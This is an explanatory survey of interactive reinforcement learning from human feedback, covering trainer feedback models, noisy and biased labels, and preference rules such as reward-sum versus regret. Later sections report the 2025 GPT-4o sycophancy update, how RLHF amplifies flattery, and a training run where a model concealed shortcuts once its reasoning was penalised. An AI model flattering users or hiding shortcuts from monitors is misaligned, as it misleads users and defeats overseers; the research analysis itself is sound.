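TAMER, policy shaping and the Bayesian learner all assume that a trainer would judge the same action the same way whatever the learner usually does. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that this was wrong, since trainers probably expect more from a learner that is doing well. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile quickly without walking on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

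Each participant then trained the dog for three rounds. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step, on a scale from −50 to +50.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked across the green tiles | +9.8 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 |
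| Took the shortest route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. This feedback is policy-dependent, because people judged the action relative to how the learner was behaving at the time.

An action's advantage also changes with the learner's policy. Suppose three actions in a state are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of +1. Once the learner always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −1, and the best has an advantage of zero because it is no longer an improvement. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would therefore reward a partly correct action at first, punish it once the learner had improved, and gradually stop praising what the learner already does well.

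Human feedback only roughly fits this model. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it always does, so the step's advantage is zero, but people gave it the harshest punishment (though the difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not significant). In the garden, people kept rewarding correct steps even after days of perfect behaviour, when the advantage of such a step is also zero. The experiment shows that earlier behaviour can change whether people reward or punish a step, but not that they calculate advantages.

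Some reinforcement learning programs, called actor-critic methods, have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates whether each action turned out better than expected. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, replaces the second part with the trainer. It stores a set of adjustable numbers, θ, that determine how likely each action is, and changes them after each feedback f:

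change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by the probability compensates for frequent actions getting feedback more often.

Take a dog with a single number θ for tile 3, which goes right with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The formula then becomes simple:

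- After a step right, θ changes by α × f × (1 − P)
- After a step left, θ changes by −α × f × P

With α = 1, a dog that goes right half the time will go right 62% of the time after getting +1 for going right. If the dog already goes right 90% of the time, the same reward raises that only to 91%, while a −1 for going left raises it to 96%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so the dog keeps what it has learned when the trainer stops responding.

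MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback equals the advantage, the learner converges on a policy that no small change can improve. This still holds if the trainer adds the same bonus, say 0.5, to all feedback, because the extra pushes towards right and left cancel out on average. But a single update can mislead a new dog, because praise for a wrong step makes that step more likely for a while.

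The real-time version runs these steps:

1. Choose an action according to the current probabilities.
2. Match any feedback with what the learner was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
3. Share the feedback with still earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ (lambda) at every step.
4. Change θ accordingly and continue.

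One of the paper's authors used COACH to train the wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the program allowed 0.2 seconds for the trainer to react. The trainer could give a reward of −1, +1 or +4. The trace for the +4 reward faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still got 70% of full credit.

This let the trainer use a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4 reward for the whole sequence. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. The comparison was informal and involved one expert trainer, and the version of TAMER used had no way to reward such a long sequence.

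The drawback of long traces is that, over time, each action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it, reduced by λ per step, so λ works like a discount factor. In the corridor with +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, a COACH dog with λ = 0.95 would learn to pace, just as the far-sighted Q-learning dog did. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether feedback takes the form of rewards, advantages or comments on the policy. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three.

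### Deep networks and current methods

The original designs used tables or simple formulas, often with features chosen by hand. Later researchers kept the ideas but used deep neural networks, which can learn from camera images and other complex input. *Deep TAMER* (2017) did this for TAMER, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did it for COACH.

The deep version of COACH accepts only −1, 0 or +1, so the trainer's feedback determines the direction of a change but gives little information about its size. The reaction-time setting also had to increase, from 0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot to just over one second for the new task and trainers. An engineer should therefore measure the delay for each new task.

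Policy shaping needed a larger change, because a program that works from camera images almost never encounters exactly the same state twice and so can't count votes for each one. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a network to estimate whether an action is truly right, treating the votes as unreliable evidence. They combine its output with a program that learns from the task's own rewards. In simulations, the method did at least as well as the alternatives when averaged over several settings.

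A more recent approach changes what the trainer tells the program. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use comments such as "more to the left", which say how to improve an action and not just whether it was good. Their method has four steps:

1. The program tries random actions, and the trainer says in which direction each should change.
2. A neural network learns to predict these corrections, including for situations that the trainer has never judged.
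3. In every second attempt at the task, the program proposes an action and the network corrects it repeatedly, until the action hardly changes or the program reaches a limit.
4. The program learns from the task's own rewards in all attempts, and after a set number of them it continues without the corrections.

In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 comments reduced the necessary training by about a third. Feedback that only rated actions as good or bad needed five times as many labels for the same gain. When a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, comments were almost ten times as efficient as ratings. Demonstrations did better still, with only 50 to 100 needed, but giving one requires the trainer to know the correct action.

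In nearly all these tests, a program gave the comments in place of a person. Schiavi and colleagues then trained a navigation policy with comments from a person and ran it on a real robot. This shows that the method can work outside a simulation, but leaves open how reliably ordinary people can give such comments. The method also requires actions that have a direction, such as steering or aiming, so it would help little with a choice between two buttons.

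The older ideas are now a small part of a larger field. In the 2026 review of shaping methods, Bahrpeyma lists twelve families of methods that change rewards during training, including interactive human shaping and learning from people's preferences between alternatives. How fast the guidance can change without making the learner unstable is still an open problem, according to the review. This matters for live feedback, because the trainer's standards and the program's behaviour change together. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* adds that a learner must detect when its model can't represent what the person is trying to teach. For example, a program that stores only "right" or "wrong" for each action can't represent "good enough for now".

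### Choosing a design

The experiments used different tasks and different trainers, so an engineer can't tell from their success rates which design is best. The choice should depend on how the intended trainers behave. The engineer can learn much of this before building the learner by running a short trial in which a few trainers judge a program that follows a script, as MacGlashan and colleagues did. If the script includes about twenty actions that are clearly right and twenty that are clearly wrong, the responses give rough values for C and both silence rates. The timing of the key presses gives the reaction delay. The script should also include the same mediocre action after a run of bad behaviour and after a run of good behaviour. If trainers reward it after the bad run and punish it after the good one, their feedback is policy-dependent.

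| What the trial shows | Design to try | What to set beforehand | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers respond to most actions and keep the same standard, and the task has no score of its own | TAMER | The range of reaction delays; one fixed size for all rewards | The program drops a behaviour right after a reward |
| Trainers judge right and wrong fairly reliably, and the task has its own score | Policy shaping | C, and whether several actions can be right in the same state | New corrections have no effect because old approvals outnumber them |
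| Trainers are often silent, and much more often after one kind of action than the other | I-SABL | How often trainers misjudge an action | The program drops a correct behaviour when the trainer stops responding |
| Trainers reward an improvement and later punish the same action | COACH | The reaction delay, the learning rate and a short trace | The program paces or circles |

If the trial shows two of these patterns at once, the engineer should consider which mistake would do more harm. Suppose trainers rarely punish, but also stop rewarding what the learner has mastered. I-SABL would learn faster at the start but might later abandon correct behaviour, while COACH would keep what it had learned but learn nothing from the silences. COACH is the safer choice for a robot that must keep working after its owner stops giving feedback.

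## Protecting the learner from wrong, biased and inconsistent feedback

An engineer can allow for slow reactions and rare punishments and still end up with a badly taught learner, because the judgement behind the feedback may be wrong. Suppose several people score clips of the dog in the nine-tile garden. One sometimes presses the wrong key (*random error*). Another gives a clumsy detour +0.6 on the first day and −0.4 on the eighth, because by then he expects better (*drift*). Two others *disagree* because one wants a quick route and the other wants undamaged flowerbeds. All of them give higher scores when the dog wags its tail, although wagging has nothing to do with reaching the house (*systematic bias*).

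### What more feedback can fix

Suppose people label each of the dog's steps as right or wrong, and each label is correct 60% of the time. A developer collects several labels for every step and uses the majority label. The table shows how often the majority is correct. In the last column, a shared bias has reduced each label's accuracy to 40%.

| Labels per step | Independent errors, 60% correct | Everyone makes the same errors, 60% correct | Shared bias, 40% correct |
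|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 2% |

Independent errors cancel out as labels accumulate. If everyone has misread the same rule, more labels only repeat the mistake. And if a bias makes the wrong answer more common than the right one, adding labels makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

Real labels are usually more accurate on some steps than on others. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the steps, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a wagging tail misleads them. Their average accuracy is 60%. With 101 labels per step, the majority is right on nearly all of the ordinary steps and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at about 80%. The developer can't infer this limit from the average accuracy of a single label.

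A learner also becomes more confident in a shared error. If it assumes each label is right 60% of the time and gets 60 labels for the wrong answer and 40 for the right one, the consistency formula from policy shaping gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 for the wrong answer.

### Estimating how reliable a teacher is

The simplest way to measure a teacher's reliability is to mix in some actions whose correct label the developer already knows. If there are none, the developer can use the agreement between teachers. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cat 60%, with independent errors and only two possible labels. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann and Ben agree on

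0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the actions

Ann and Cat agree on 58%, and Ben and Cat on 56%. The developer sees only these three rates, but can work backwards from them. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For Ann, the calculation is then

√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, and (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9

which is her true accuracy. The same method gives the right answers for Ben and Cat. The developer can then weight each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the teacher is right, which is 2.20 for Ann, 1.39 for Ben and 0.41 for Cat. Ann's vote outweighs the other two combined.

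The method fails badly if teachers share errors. Suppose Ben and Cat have the same misconception, always give the same label and are right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every action and with Ann on 58%. The calculation therefore rates Ben and Cat as perfect and Ann as 58% accurate, so the developer would almost entirely ignore Ann, the best teacher.

### Asking again

Asking the same teacher twice helps to distinguish random slips from fixed mistakes. If random slips leave a teacher right only 60% of the time, he will repeat his label on just 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the actions. A teacher with the same accuracy who has misunderstood a rule will repeat his labels nearly every time. A teacher who is always right is also consistent, so the developer still needs a few known answers to tell him from one who has misunderstood a rule.

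Repeated questions can also reveal drift in the teacher's standard. The developer can mix some clips from the first day with those from the eighth. If most of the old clips now get lower scores, the standard has risen. If about as many scores rise as fall, the differences are probably random. The test requires recordings and a teacher who doesn't remember the earlier answers.

### Comparing instead of scoring

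When a teacher's standards drift, averaging the scores can rank behaviors in the wrong order. Suppose a program has to find a treasure. At first it only wanders, and the teacher gives it +0.6 for trying. Later it sometimes heads straight for the treasure, but by then the teacher expects this and gives only +0.1, and gives −0.4 for wandering. If the program has wandered nine times early and once late, wandering has an average score of +0.5. A reward model that fits the scores will rate wandering above going to the treasure, though the teacher has never preferred it. Comparing the two late scores gives the correct order.

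Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, built a method on this idea. They used recordings from an earlier system called GUIDE, in which 50 people had each scored programs continuously on a scale from −1 to +1 in three video games: five minutes of bowling, ten of a treasure hunt and ten of hide-and-seek. GUIDE fitted a model to the scores so that training could continue after the person had left. Pref-GUIDE keeps the recordings but treats them differently:

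1. Take ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds of play.
2. Compare every pair among them, which gives 45 comparisons.
3. Count a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on the full scale.
4. Fit a reward model to the comparisons, and let it go on training the program.

The reward model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two clips' rewards, R, into a probability:

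P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%. Only the difference counts, so it doesn't matter whether the teacher was strict or generous in those five seconds.

Ji and Chen suspected that teachers' expectations rise as the program improves. When they grouped clips by visual similarity, clips that looked almost the same but came from different times in the session often had very different scores. Either a higher standard or a lapse of attention could cause this inconsistency, and the teacher may have known of a difference between two clips that look alike. MacGlashan and colleagues' detour experiment is better evidence that standards shift, because it varied only what the dog had done before.

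All methods started from the same saved programs and the same human feedback, so any difference came from how they processed the feedback. Training then continued without people for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE's scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Performance fell when the researchers compared scores from the whole session or removed the rule about ties. Ji and Chen report learning curves without effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a developer would gain elsewhere.

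Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward for every step, because it raises both clips' totals equally. But in the three-tile corridor, an extra 0.5 per step made a far-sighted dog pace forever instead of entering the goal. A developer who trains a far-sighted learner on comparisons in an episodic task therefore has to set the constant deliberately.

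### When teachers disagree

To account for differences between the 50 teachers, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each. The models then voted on each pair of clips, and the share of votes became the label for a final reward model. If 48 of the 50 models vote for one clip, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 3.2. If only 30 do, the difference is about 0.4, so the program gets less extra reward for following a narrow majority.

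This version did better than GUIDE and the separate comparison models in all three games, whether it used 15 people or all 50. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also did better than rewards that experts had designed around distance and exploration. A plain majority vote did worse, so the degree of agreement mattered. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one data set worked better in bowling but worse in the two harder games.

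The weaker teachers cast winning votes about as often as the others. The 15 people with the lowest test scores, 30% of the total, cast 30% of the winning votes in bowling, and their share was similar in the other games. The improvement therefore probably came from individual errors cancelling out. Voting would not have corrected a habit that most of the 50 people shared, such as praising exploration too much.

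A vote is also the wrong remedy if people disagree because they want different things. If 30 people want the dog to take the quick route and 20 want to save the flowerbeds, nobody has made an error, but the final reward model favours the quick route. Cobot avoided this by learning each user's preferences separately. That is possible when the learner serves one person at a time, but a dog in a shared garden has to take one route.

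### Ratings that only need the right order

Someone comparing two clips can't say that both were terrible. Someone rating them "bad", "neutral" or "good" can, but people use these ratings differently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes a method called R4 that uses only the order of the ratings. R4 picks one clip from each rating class, adds up the reward that its model predicts for each clip, and ranks the clips by this total. It then adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and it falls to zero once the model swaps the first and third clips.

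The baseline was an earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), which assigns each rating a fixed band of predicted reward and pulls every clip towards the middle of its band. Two clips with the same rating therefore get similar predicted rewards, even if the teacher considers one barely good and the other excellent. R4 allows their predicted rewards to differ.

Kharyal and colleagues tested both methods on ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. Raters could choose how many classes to use, add a new class when they saw something worse than before, and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers took 100 ratings per person and task, trained five reward models on them, and used each model to train a new program. The table shows the average return these programs earned under the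 task's own reward, which neither method had used.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping forward | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

Programs trained with R4 also learned significantly faster. Their results were only slightly worse than with simulated ratings, although the participants used from 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar returns. In simulations with feedback during training, R4 ended with higher returns than RbRL and three comparison-based methods on four of six tasks.

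The difference between the methods is large for such a small study, but six of the eight people had a background in machine learning or another area of AI. They also had instructions on what good and bad behaviour looked like, which would have reduced disagreement.

Kharyal and colleagues worked out which errors R4 can tolerate. When errors are random, the model learns the average rating each clip would get. For example, if a poor clip gets a 0 or a 2 equally often and a good clip gets a 1 or a 2 equally often, the poor clip beats the good one in a quarter of cases. But the poor clip averages 1.0 and the good clip 1.5, so R4 ranks them correctly. Ranking, like voting, does not remove systematic bias. If people are impressed by fast, unstable movements and give the poor clip an average of 1.7, R4 will learn to rank it above the good one.

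### Adding a reward from the task itself

A developer can also combine the human signal with a measure that doesn't depend on human judgement, such as whether the robot delivered the object. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this with a very noisy signal. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. A program estimated the probability of this response, and the robot's reward combined 1 minus that probability with a reward for success and a penalty for collisions.

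A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and move it without hitting the objects around it. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with the combined reward. It never succeeded with only the rewards for success and collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with extra rewards that engineers had designed for staying close to the best path. The program that read the brain signals was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people, but barely better than guessing for some. Kim and colleagues used recordings from an earlier experiment in which the same people watched a real robot. The result therefore supports the idea that a learner can tolerate noisy readings of human reactions, but it doesn't show that people would react usefully to the simulated arm.

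How much protection the task reward gives depends on its weight and on what it measures. Suppose a chatbot gets a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while users give the correct answer 0.3 and a flattering wrong one 0.8. The developer adds the users' scores to the task reward after multiplying them by a weight w. The correct answer earns more as long as

1 + 0.3w > 0.8w

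which means w must be less than 2. If the question is one that the developer can't check, such as whether a business plan is any good, the task reward is the same for both answers. The flattering one then wins at any weight above zero.

### Biases that feedback can't reveal

A biased teacher's feedback can look exactly like that of an unbiased teacher with different aims. If a teacher gives the dog +0.6 for a detour, the detour may be worth 0.6 to her, or it may be worth 0.1 and she adds 0.5 because the dog wags its tail on the way. The learner sees only the sum. If the dog always wags its tail on the detour, more scores won't separate the two parts, however many she gives.

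Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a result of this kind for people who choose between options and learn from the outcomes. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user mistakes 10% of successes for failures and 30% of failures for successes. The user then experiences success rates of

- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78%
- 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54%

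An unbiased user whose options really succeed 78% and 54% of the time will make every sequence of choices with exactly the same probability as the biased user. An observer that sees only the choices therefore learns nothing about which user it is watching, however long it watches. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, three methods of telling the users apart were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

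Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias tends to overlook the failures of an option he expects to succeed, so he may stick with a bad option forever. Compared with always choosing the best option, the simulated biased user had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. The observer can detect this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, because only a biased user will keep choosing it.

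In the simulations, 16 rounds of forced failures were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. A gentler version that intervened only when the user chose the option himself took 27 rounds, but exposed an unbiased user to only about 10 failures. The test can't detect a user who sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures, because forced failures look the same to him as to an unbiased user. It is unknown whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

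Biechy and colleagues studied simulated users making choices, not people giving rewards. They warn that real people would not tolerate 16 failures in a row, and they call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. The corresponding intervention for a teacher is milder, because the developer changes only the feature that may be causing the bias. For example, the developer can show the same detour with and without tail-wagging. If the teacher scores it 0.6 with wagging and 0.1 without, wagging accounts for 0.5 of the score. That 0.5 is a bias only if the teacher doesn't actually care about wagging, which only the teacher can confirm. The developer must also have thought of wagging as a possible cause before running the test.

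A learner that knows its teacher's bias can correct for it. A teacher who gets 90% of yes-or-no judgements wrong is as informative as one who gets 90% right, provided the learner knows to reverse them. If the learner assumes this teacher is usually right, it becomes confident in the wrong answers. As Biechy and colleagues recount, Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in 2021 that a known form of irrationality can either help or hinder a learner trying to infer what a person wants. A mistaken model of the teacher can ruin the teaching, as it did when Loftin and colleagues' learner misinterpreted its trainer's silence.

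### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the effect and began withdrawing the update the next day.

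According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the chatbot example, the weight w had become too large. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. Other changes in the update, including to how the model used its memory of a user, may also have contributed.

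Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If users approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would include tests for sycophancy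 in its reviews and would block a release over behaviour problems even if the user trials looked good.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild bias in people's ratings into a strong one in the model. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means fitting a reward model to people's comparisons and then training the language model to earn more of that reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of about 0.5. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees:

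new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward difference)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards, and the formula assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time after it at β = 1 and 76% at β = 4. Collecting more comparisons would measure the reward difference of 0.5 more precisely but would not remove it. A model that never agreed with the false belief before training would not change, because it would produce no agreeing answers to reinforce.

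To see how common such reward differences are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and there, generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more frequent. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made agreement less frequent.

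ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs up or down were rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent rater may not. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness.

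Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the difference and brings the model back to agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. A similar penalty reduced sycophancy in earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman. To apply the penalty, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing without openly agreeing.

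Google saw a related problem in a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion did not show that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

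## Training the teacher and changing the question

The methods for handling late, generous or biased feedback change the program. A developer can also help people give the kind of signal the program is already designed to use. Most research on this concerns comparisons, in which a person watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. Fitting a reward model to many such choices requires a rule for how a person's goals lead to choices. If people follow a different rule, even careful and honest answers can teach the program the wrong reward.

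### By reward collected or by regret

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. Coins disappear once collected. In one segment, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

The *reward-sum model*, also known as the partial return model, assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment. The detour earns −3 + 2 = −1 and the direct segment earns −3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference of 2 into a probability:

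P(detour preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88

The *regret model* assumes that people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When the result of every move is certain,

regret = value of first state − (rewards in the segment + value of last state)

Under the best policy, the first state has a value of 50 − 5 = 45. The direct segment leaves the van two moves from the destination, where the value is 48, and the detour leaves it eight moves away, where the value is 42:

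- Direct: 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0
- Detour: 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4

The regret of 4 is the cost of six extra moves, three out and three back, less the two coins. The model puts the difference in regret into the same formula:

P(detour preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^4) = 0.02

Two people who both want the van to make as much money as possible could therefore give opposite answers if they follow different rules.

The models also differ when luck plays a part. Suppose a bet loses 10 half the time and wins 11 the other half, which makes it worth taking. Someone who always picks the segment with more reward ranks winning above not betting, and not betting above losing. But they would give the same ranking if the prize were only 9, which would make the bet a bad one, so the program can't learn from the ranking whether to bet. Someone who answers by regret prefers the bet when the prize is 11, even after seeing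 it lose, and prefers not to bet when the prize is 9.

### What a program learns from the wrong rule

Suppose people choose the detour because it has the higher reward sum, but the program is built to treat their choices as based on regret. The program will infer that the detour was a good decision. If its model already includes a reward of −1 for each move and a destination worth reaching, it must infer that a coin is worth more than 3, because two coins have to outweigh six extra moves.

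The opposite mistake, in which people answer by regret but the program assumes they answer by reward sums, can do less harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The program learns the advantage of each move under the best policy and treats it as a reward. For the van, that is 0 for a move towards the destination and a negative number for a wasteful one. Like the rewards from ideal potentials, these can teach even a short-sighted learner. But comparisons between segments of equal length leave the constant undetermined, and that constant can still keep a far-sighted van from ever arriving.

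The result can be much worse if the program attaches rewards to places instead of moves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who judge a segment by adding the value of its last state to its rewards. A program that assumes they only sum the rewards can then mistake a place's value for its reward. Suppose a goal gives 20, the place just before it gives −1 per step, and after each success the agent waits 98 steps on average before it can try again. A full cycle of 100 steps earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the place before the goal is +1 instead of −1, the agent can collect 1 per step by staying there forever, but only 0.21 per step by going to the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

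Researchers have proposed models that avoid this confusion. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a program can infer people's goals, whatever they expect to happen next, if it takes those expectations into account. *SP3O* (2026) describes a model between the reward-sum and regret models. It includes the value of what follows a segment, but assumes only that the person knows what the policy under evaluation would lead to, not that they know the best possible behaviour.

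### Which rule people follow

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the two rules using a task in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. The grid had coins, a destination, roadblocks, rough brick roads and sheep. Hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the trip. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money and practiced driving the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who seemed not to have understood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

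They scored each model's predictions by average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answer the person chose. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the reward-sum model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical chosen answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model fits better, but it leaves much of what people did unexplained.

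A second test used only pairs with the same difference in reward sum. People were significantly more likely to choose a segment that improved the van's position. If they cared only about reward sums, the value of the place where the van ended up would have made no difference. This happened even though Knox and colleagues had designed the grid to make the best route hard to find from most squares, which should have made it harder to answer by regret.

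The regret model also led to better rewards when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, it produced a near-optimal van more often than the reward-sum model did. With several hundred, both models always produced one. The reward-sum model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had added pairs in which one trip ended early, which contain information about the undetermined constant. Without those pairs, its van did worse than one moving at random.

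The main drawback of the regret model is the amount of computation it requires. To calculate regret, the program must estimate the best behaviour for every reward function it considers, which is hard in a large task. A developer may therefore prefer the reward-sum model even though it describes people less accurately. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this choice by building regret directly into the training of a language model.

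### Three ways to change the answers

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to follow whichever rule the program assumes. They reused the delivery task and changed what people saw, what they had learned, or what question they answered.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's reward sum on the screen, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but each group that saw them shifted strongly towards the rule that matched its number. Trainers on the four tiles had gained little from a preview, but these participants could almost read the answer from the number. The experiment shows that people can change how they compare segments, but it isn't a practical method, because the developer must already know the reward that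 the program is supposed to learn to display the numbers.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on other maps and got feedback on which segment was correct by that measure. They were also taught which ways of choosing to avoid, so the reward-sum group, for example, was told to ignore whether the van looked likely to do well later. Each group had 10 people, and each person then judged 50 pairs. The trained groups also got a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results combine the effects of the training and the wording.

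The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on reward sums, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage answers based on regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often the answers matched the intended rule, without and with each change. The last column compares how often the program learned a near-optimal reward when it assumed that rule.

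| Change | Intended rule | Answers that matched | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Reward sum | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Reward sum | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Reward sum | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
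| New question | Reward sum | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

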